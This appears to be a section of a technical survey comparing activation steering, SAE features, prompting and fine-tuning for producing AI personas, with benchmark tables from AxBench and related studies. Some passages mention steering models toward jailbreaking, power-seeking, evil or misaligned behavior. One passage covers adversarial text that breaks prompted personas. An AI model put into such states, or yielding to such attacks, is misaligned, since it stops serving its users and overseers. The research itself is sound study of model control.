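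*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the best steering direction can vary. Its method maps activations into a space of polynomial combinations, takes a step there and maps the result back, which produces a curved path. For corrigibility, different clusters of activations had different best steering directions. On multiple-choice questions, the curved method raised power-seeking answers in Llama 3.2 1B by 47 points, compared with 16 for a straight vector. The advantage disappeared in open-ended writing, which is closer to playing a persona. Across four traits and two small models, the straight vector did better in four comparisons, the curved method did better in three, and they tied in one. For rudeness in Llama, the straight vector raised the trait score by 86 points and the curved method raised it by 26.

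Better tuning may also make simple addition work. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that adding vectors for language, jailbreaking and conciseness works reliably when each has a suitable layer and strength. But these attributes are mostly unrelated, while a persona often combines related traits. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) limited the range of steering and made the vectors perpendicular, but some interference remained. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, probably because some examples written to show only one of them showed both. A nonlinear rule trained on the same examples would have the same problem.

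## Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

A simpler alternative to all of these steering methods is to describe the captain in a system prompt or fine-tune the model on examples of his lessons. If a paragraph of instructions produces a better captain than 20 features do, few people will build personas from features, although features might still help to explain or edit a persona.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

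A fair comparison gives every method the same target persona, the same information about it, and the same tuning effort. If the prompt mentions the captain's forty years at sea, the examples used to build the vector should too. Trying 14 strengths for a vector but only one draft of a prompt favors the vector, and an untuned vector is at a similar disadvantage against a polished prompt.

Steering strength is hardest to match, because stronger steering usually adds more of the trait but makes the text less coherent. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) adjusted each vector's strength until its responses were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared trait scores. In Qwen2.5 7B, prompting averaged 71.6 out of 100 across three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). A difference-in-means vector scored 74.8 when the text only had to reach a coherence of 80, but 34.8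 when it had to be as coherent as the prompted text.

Even scores that count both expression and fluency are comparable only if they come from the same test procedure. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that uses low-rank adapters, scored about 0.64 out of 2 for Gemma 2 2B in the original AxBench study. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA with the same model and benchmark, but with different instructions and responses half as long.

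### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, ran the best-known comparison. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two layers of each, and 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was the label of an SAE feature. The steering test had four steps:

1. Collect 144 example responses per concept. A language model writes the half that include the concept, and the model under test writes the other half without it.
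2. Fit each method to these examples. For prompting, a language model instead writes an instruction to include the concept.
3. Have the model answer ten general requests. For steering methods, try 14 strengths, choose the best one on five requests and report the score on the other five.
4. Have a judge model give 0, 1 or 2 points each for the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, and take the harmonic mean.

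The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero. A model that talks fluently about ships but ignores the child's sum gets 2, 0 and 2, so its overall score is 0.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. The detection score in the table is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
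| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen from the examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

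Averaged across the 2B and 9B models, prompting scored more than five times as high as a single SAE feature. Prompting scored 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the scores for SAE features barely changed (0.16 and 0.17). Larger models follow instructions better, so the gap may be even wider in the larger models that most people use.

AxBench's targets are single concepts, not personas. No response had to combine several traits, maintain a self-description or stay in character over a conversation. The SAE method also used only one feature per concept, so AxBench doesn't measure how well a combination of 20 features would work.

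The benchmark favors SAEs in one respect, because every target comes from a feature in the dictionary. But an automatic process produced the labels, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it tends to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the feature can't produce what the label names. Choosing a feature from the examples instead of its label made detection much better but steering slightly worse.

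ReFT-r1 also steers with one direction, which the researchers trained to make the example responses more likely, and it scored three times as high as the SAE. The SAE's low score is therefore not due only to the limits of adding one fixed direction.

### Training a vector to imitate a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte improved on this by measuring what a prompt does inside the model. They generated a response with a trait prompt, fed the same response back to the model without the prompt, and subtracted the two sets of activations. The prompt's effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. They therefore trained a vector z with a strength that depends on the activation:

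h′ = h + α · ReLU(h · w + b) · z

Here w and b determine where the vector acts, and training minimizes the squared difference from the prompted activations. The researchers also trained a version with a constant strength. The table gives average scores for the three traits at the prompt's level of coherence:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
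| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained, one layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained, all layers, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained, all layers, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Dense steering can match prompting on single traits. Varying the steering strength helped a lot at one layer but made little difference when steering was applied to every layer. With constant steering, later layers partly moved the effect to the tokens where a prompt would have produced it.

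On AxBench, the all-layer version with varying strength scored higher than prompting on both models (0.871 vs. 0.731 and 1.120 vs. 1.075), but its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. A constant vector at a single layer of the 9B model scored 0.903, compared with 0.191 for an SAE feature at the same layer. The trained vector would be a better target for sparse decomposition than a difference-in-means vector because it is known to steer well.

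This method needs a prompt that already works, so it copies a character rather than building one from parts. With only one direction per layer, it could barely imitate some of the instructions in a test of formatting instructions, and prompting scored higher in two of four models. A captain with several traits may also need several directions.

### Better labels for SAE features

*Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reply to AxBench, argues that poor labels explain much of the SAEs' low score. Jørgensen and Hansen relabeled features of Gemma 2 9B with data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic. They matched a feature to a tag if the feature was active on an unusually large share of a post's tokens when the post had that tag. They dropped features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches.

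On several forums, steering with one of these features scored about as well as LoRA had for this model in AxBench (about 0.6), where the original SAE features had scored 0.14 to 0.19. Prompting also improved, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than many of the original labels, and it still scored higher than steering. The two methods scored similarly for the concept itself, so most of the remaining gap was in relevance and fluency. When Jørgensen and Hansen strengthened a "China" feature and asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model wrote a guide to Beijing.

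The reply changed the targets as well as the labels. AxBench fixes a concept first and then measures how well each method expresses it, whereas the reply's procedure keeps only topics that the dictionary represents well. Someone building the captain has to start from the character, whose gruff replies don't correspond to any Stack Exchange tag. The same procedure failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature and say AxBench used one for all features. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept, so this difference probably doesn't explain the improvement.

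Steering worked roughly as well with dictionaries that had about 10 active features per token as with less sparse ones. But each test used only a single feature to steer, so this result doesn't indicate how many features a persona needs.

### Traits are easier to steer than characters

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared dense steering with prompting on 50 targets, some of them much closer to personas. They steered Llama 3.1 8B at one layer with difference-in-means vectors, and compared this with a prompt of the form "You are [persona description]". A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100:

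| Target | Dense steering | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen tendencies the model already has but is poor at supplying knowledge, such as Curie's biography or a pirate's vocabulary. If they are right, a vector could make the captain gruff but wouldn't supply the details of his past.

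The scores don't fully support that conclusion, because the comparison did not hold coherence fixed. Steered text averaged 49.3 for coherence and prompted text about 88, so steering's small lead on traits might disappear at equal coherence. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, archetypes reached higher peak scores than personality traits, at modest strengths, so oversteering may explain part of the pirate's low score. Public figures did worst in that test too, so the explanation about knowledge is more convincing for them.

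In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used linear regression to find directions in the activations that predict the trait scores. These directions cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait. Steering along the extraversion direction also changed the statement the model chose to describe itself from "I have little to say" to "I make friends easily".

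However, steering had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and it had no effect on the choice of statements once the prompt described an extroverted character. Frising and Balcells suggest that explicit descriptions dominate steering. Their intervention was fairly weak, since they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt. Descriptions don't always dominate, because activation capping weakened harmful characters that came from prompts.

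The way they found the directions may also have contributed, because directions that predict a trait don't always steer it. In AxBench, linear probes detected concepts as well as difference-in-means vectors did but steered less than half as well.

### Imitating a translator

Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, made the comparison that comes closest to holding the data fixed. They used novels in seven languages, each with two professional English translations. The task was to translate new paragraphs in the style of one of the two translators, given 20 examples of that translator's work.

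For SAE steering, the researchers encoded activations for the human translations and the model's own, and selected the 40 features that best distinguished the two sets. They moved those features toward their average values for the chosen translator. The other methods used the same 20 examples to fill the prompt, to produce a written description of the style, or to compute or train a vector.

A classifier estimated the probability that each result was by the intended translator, by the other translator or by a machine. Each cell gives the average probability for the intended translator, followed by a standard measure of translation quality:

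| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 0.10 / 0.69 | 0.08 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.70 |
| Written description of the style | 0.22 / 0.68 | 0.22 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.69 |
| 20 examples in the prompt | 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.31 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.73 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 / 0.67 | 0.24 / 0.70 | 0.36 / 0.70 |
| Trained edits to activations | 0.22 / 0.70 | 0.34 / 0.67 | 0.38 / 0.70 |
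| 40 SAE features | 0.27 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.72 | 0.31 / 0.72 |

Steering with 40 features did slightly better than prompting with 20 examples on the smallest model and about as well on the others. Steering was also faster, because the model didn't have to process the examples each time. The 9B model generated 25.1 tokens per second with steering and 16.8 with the long prompt. The comparison with the difference-in-means vector somewhat favored the features, because Scalena and colleagues searched widely for a good SAE strength but took the vector's strength from earlier work.

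Some of the improvement came from making the text sound more human in general rather than more like the intended translator. The averages cover both translators as targets, so a method that only made the text sound more human would give the intended translator half of the total probability assigned to the two humans. With SAE steering, the intended translator's share was about 70 percent on the Gemma models but only 53 percent on Llama (0.31 out of 0.59). Llama's features therefore captured little of the individual style, perhaps because only one layer had a suitable SAE.

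The study also shows why a style score needs a separate measure of quality. At very high strengths, the classifier labeled almost all the output in some languages as human, although the text was mostly nonsense.

Scalena and colleagues suggest that SAE steering and prompting work in similar ways. They trained a probe on prompted activations to predict whether a translation would sound human. On steered activations, it gave an average probability of 0.93 to 0.94 when steering succeeded and 0.07 to 0.12 when the output still resembled machine translation. Both methods evidently affect whatever the probe measures, but their effects could still differ in every other direction in activation space.

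A translator's style is only part of a persona, since it involves no self-description, values or memory. But the result is encouraging for the captain's voice, because it suggests that a few dozen features can work as well as the examples researchers used to choose them.

### Using features to find a prompt

Features can also guide the search for a prompt. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, from January 2026, introduced two such methods, RESGA and SAEGA. RESGA starts from a dense difference-in-means vector for an unwanted trait, and SAEGA from a weighted sum of 20 SAE features. Both then search for a prompt of eight tokens:

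1. Start with 100 candidate prompts, made of random tokens or a short phrase.
2. Use gradients to find token replacements that would move the model's activation away from the trait.
3. Keep the candidates with the best balance between this effect and how probable the model finds the text.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, then select prompts that work on other questions.

The three tasks were multiple-choice tests of sycophancy, hallucination and a preference for immediate rewards. Averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, the models chose the unwanted answer this often:

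| Method | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Immediate rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | 80% | 51% | 56% |
| Handwritten prompt | 74% | 47% | 45% |
| Dense steering | 71% | 48% | 49% |
| Prompt rewritten by GPT-4o | 61% | 45% | 37% |
| RESGA | 54% | 46% | 37% |
| SAEGA | 57% | 46% | 37% |

Both methods clearly beat handwritten prompts and dense steering but had little advantage over ProTeGi, which has GPT-4o repeatedly criticize and rewrite a prompt without looking inside the model. Overall, the 20 features guided the search no better than the dense vector did.

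RESGA and SAEGA both reached almost exactly 50 percent on sycophancy in Llama and Qwen. The researchers interpret this as neutrality, but a model that ignored the question and chose at random would score the same. The sycophantic answer was often option A, and some prompts contained the letter B, which made the model more likely to choose option B. Most prompts that started from random tokens were also unreadable, such as "bob Ancat example, Cat theyena".

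Starting the search from a phrase gave more readable prompts. One search turned "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" into "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the error rate fell from 71 to 52 percent. If small wording changes matter this much, a single handwritten prompt is a poor estimate of what prompting can do.

All of these tests suppress one trait, but a search for the captain persona would have to raise several features at once. It might only produce a clumsy description of a sea captain.

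### Do more active features mean an unnatural state?

In the same study, about 50 SAE features were active per token without intervention, more than 150 with dense steering, and 50 to 60 with SAEGA's prompts. The researchers conclude that dense steering pushes activations outside their natural range, while SAEGA keeps them inside it.

More active features could also mean a richer state. In the earlier example, the captain persona added an average of 28 active features per token. A model playing a complicated character might need more features than one answering a multiple-choice question.

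An unnatural state seems more likely here. The steering vector was meant to remove flattery, which shouldn't require a hundred additional concepts. A dense vector overlaps slightly with thousands of features, and adding it at high strength can raise many of them just above their activation thresholds. The SAE's output may then include features that play no meaningful role in the model's computation, as it did when researchers encoded steering vectors directly.

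Two controls would help settle the question. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how many features any change of that size activates. Prompting the model to behave the same way would show how many features the behavior itself involves. If the prompted captain had 80 active features and the steered one had 150, the extra 70 would probably be a side effect of steering.

### One character, four methods

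No published study appears to compare prompting, fine-tuning, a dense vector and a small set of features as ways to produce the same multi-trait character over long conversations. The closest is *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), which covers the first three. It tests 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a poetic one and one devoted to human flourishing, on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each persona is written as about ten first-person statements.

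Their fine-tuning had two stages. First, each model learned to prefer a larger model's in-character answers to its own ordinary answers. Then it trained on 12,000 texts it had written in character, such as biographies of itself and conversations between two copies. The resulting personas held up better against prompts designed to break them than those produced by system prompts or dense steering, and their responses were more coherent and realistic. The training had little or no effect on general abilities.

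Fine-tuning had far more data than the other methods, so the result doesn't show that it would outperform them with equal information. But using more data may be an advantage of fine-tuning, because the 12,000 texts let the model work out details that the ten statements left open, much as the captain's lessons would show when he softens.

Prompts are known to work less well in long conversations. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds, perhaps because attention to the system prompt weakened as the conversation grew. *DIAL* (2026) compared prompting with a trained steering method over ten turns. Steering at every token kept a concept in the text better than a prompt did, whether the prompt appeared once or in every turn. The targets were again single concepts, and steering didn't fully prevent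 drift.

Prompts are also easy to override. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), adversarial text reduced the concept scores of two prompted models to 19 and 26 percent of their original values, while a model that had learned to accept steering signals during pretraining kept 88 to 92 percent. A child who wants the answer to 7 × 8 will put some of the same pressure on the captain persona, so a fair test should include it.

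### What features offer at a lower score

A character description is already a readable list of traits, so features are useful only if they add to it. They can do so by indicating what the model is doing, since the description records only what the developer asked for. If the child keeps asking the captain for answers, the prompt still has the instruction to withhold them, but a drop in the activation of the feature for withholding answers could show that he is about to give in.

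AxBench gives some support for this use. When examples were used to choose the feature, a single SAE feature detected concepts nearly as well as a dense direction (0.917 against 0.942). Choosing the feature by its label gave only 0.695, so the labels were the weak part. Counting words did about as well as the best feature (0.914), which suggests that most of these concepts can be recognized from particular words. Detecting a trait that doesn't show in word choice, such as gruffness in a polite sentence, would be a harder test.

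The case for features may be stronger when the goal is to remove one trait and keep the rest. Deleting "gruff" from the captain's description leaves "sea captain", and the model may make him gruff anyway because old captains in fiction usually are. Subtracting a gruffness feature could reduce the trait wherever it came from. Danilov and colleagues' archivist, for example, kept her name and job without an immersion feature. Karvonen and colleagues (2024), cited by Wu and colleagues, used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in its code, with a better balance between control and side effects than the alternatives. Feature absorption could still leave the captain somewhat gruff.

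Developers can combine methods. In Heyman and Vandeputte's test of formatting instructions, using a trained vector along with the prompt raised Phi-3 Mini's accuracy from 72.5 to 89.8 percent, while coherence fell from 84.6 to 82.2. The captain's prompt could supply his history and teaching rules, and a few features could adjust how gruff he is.
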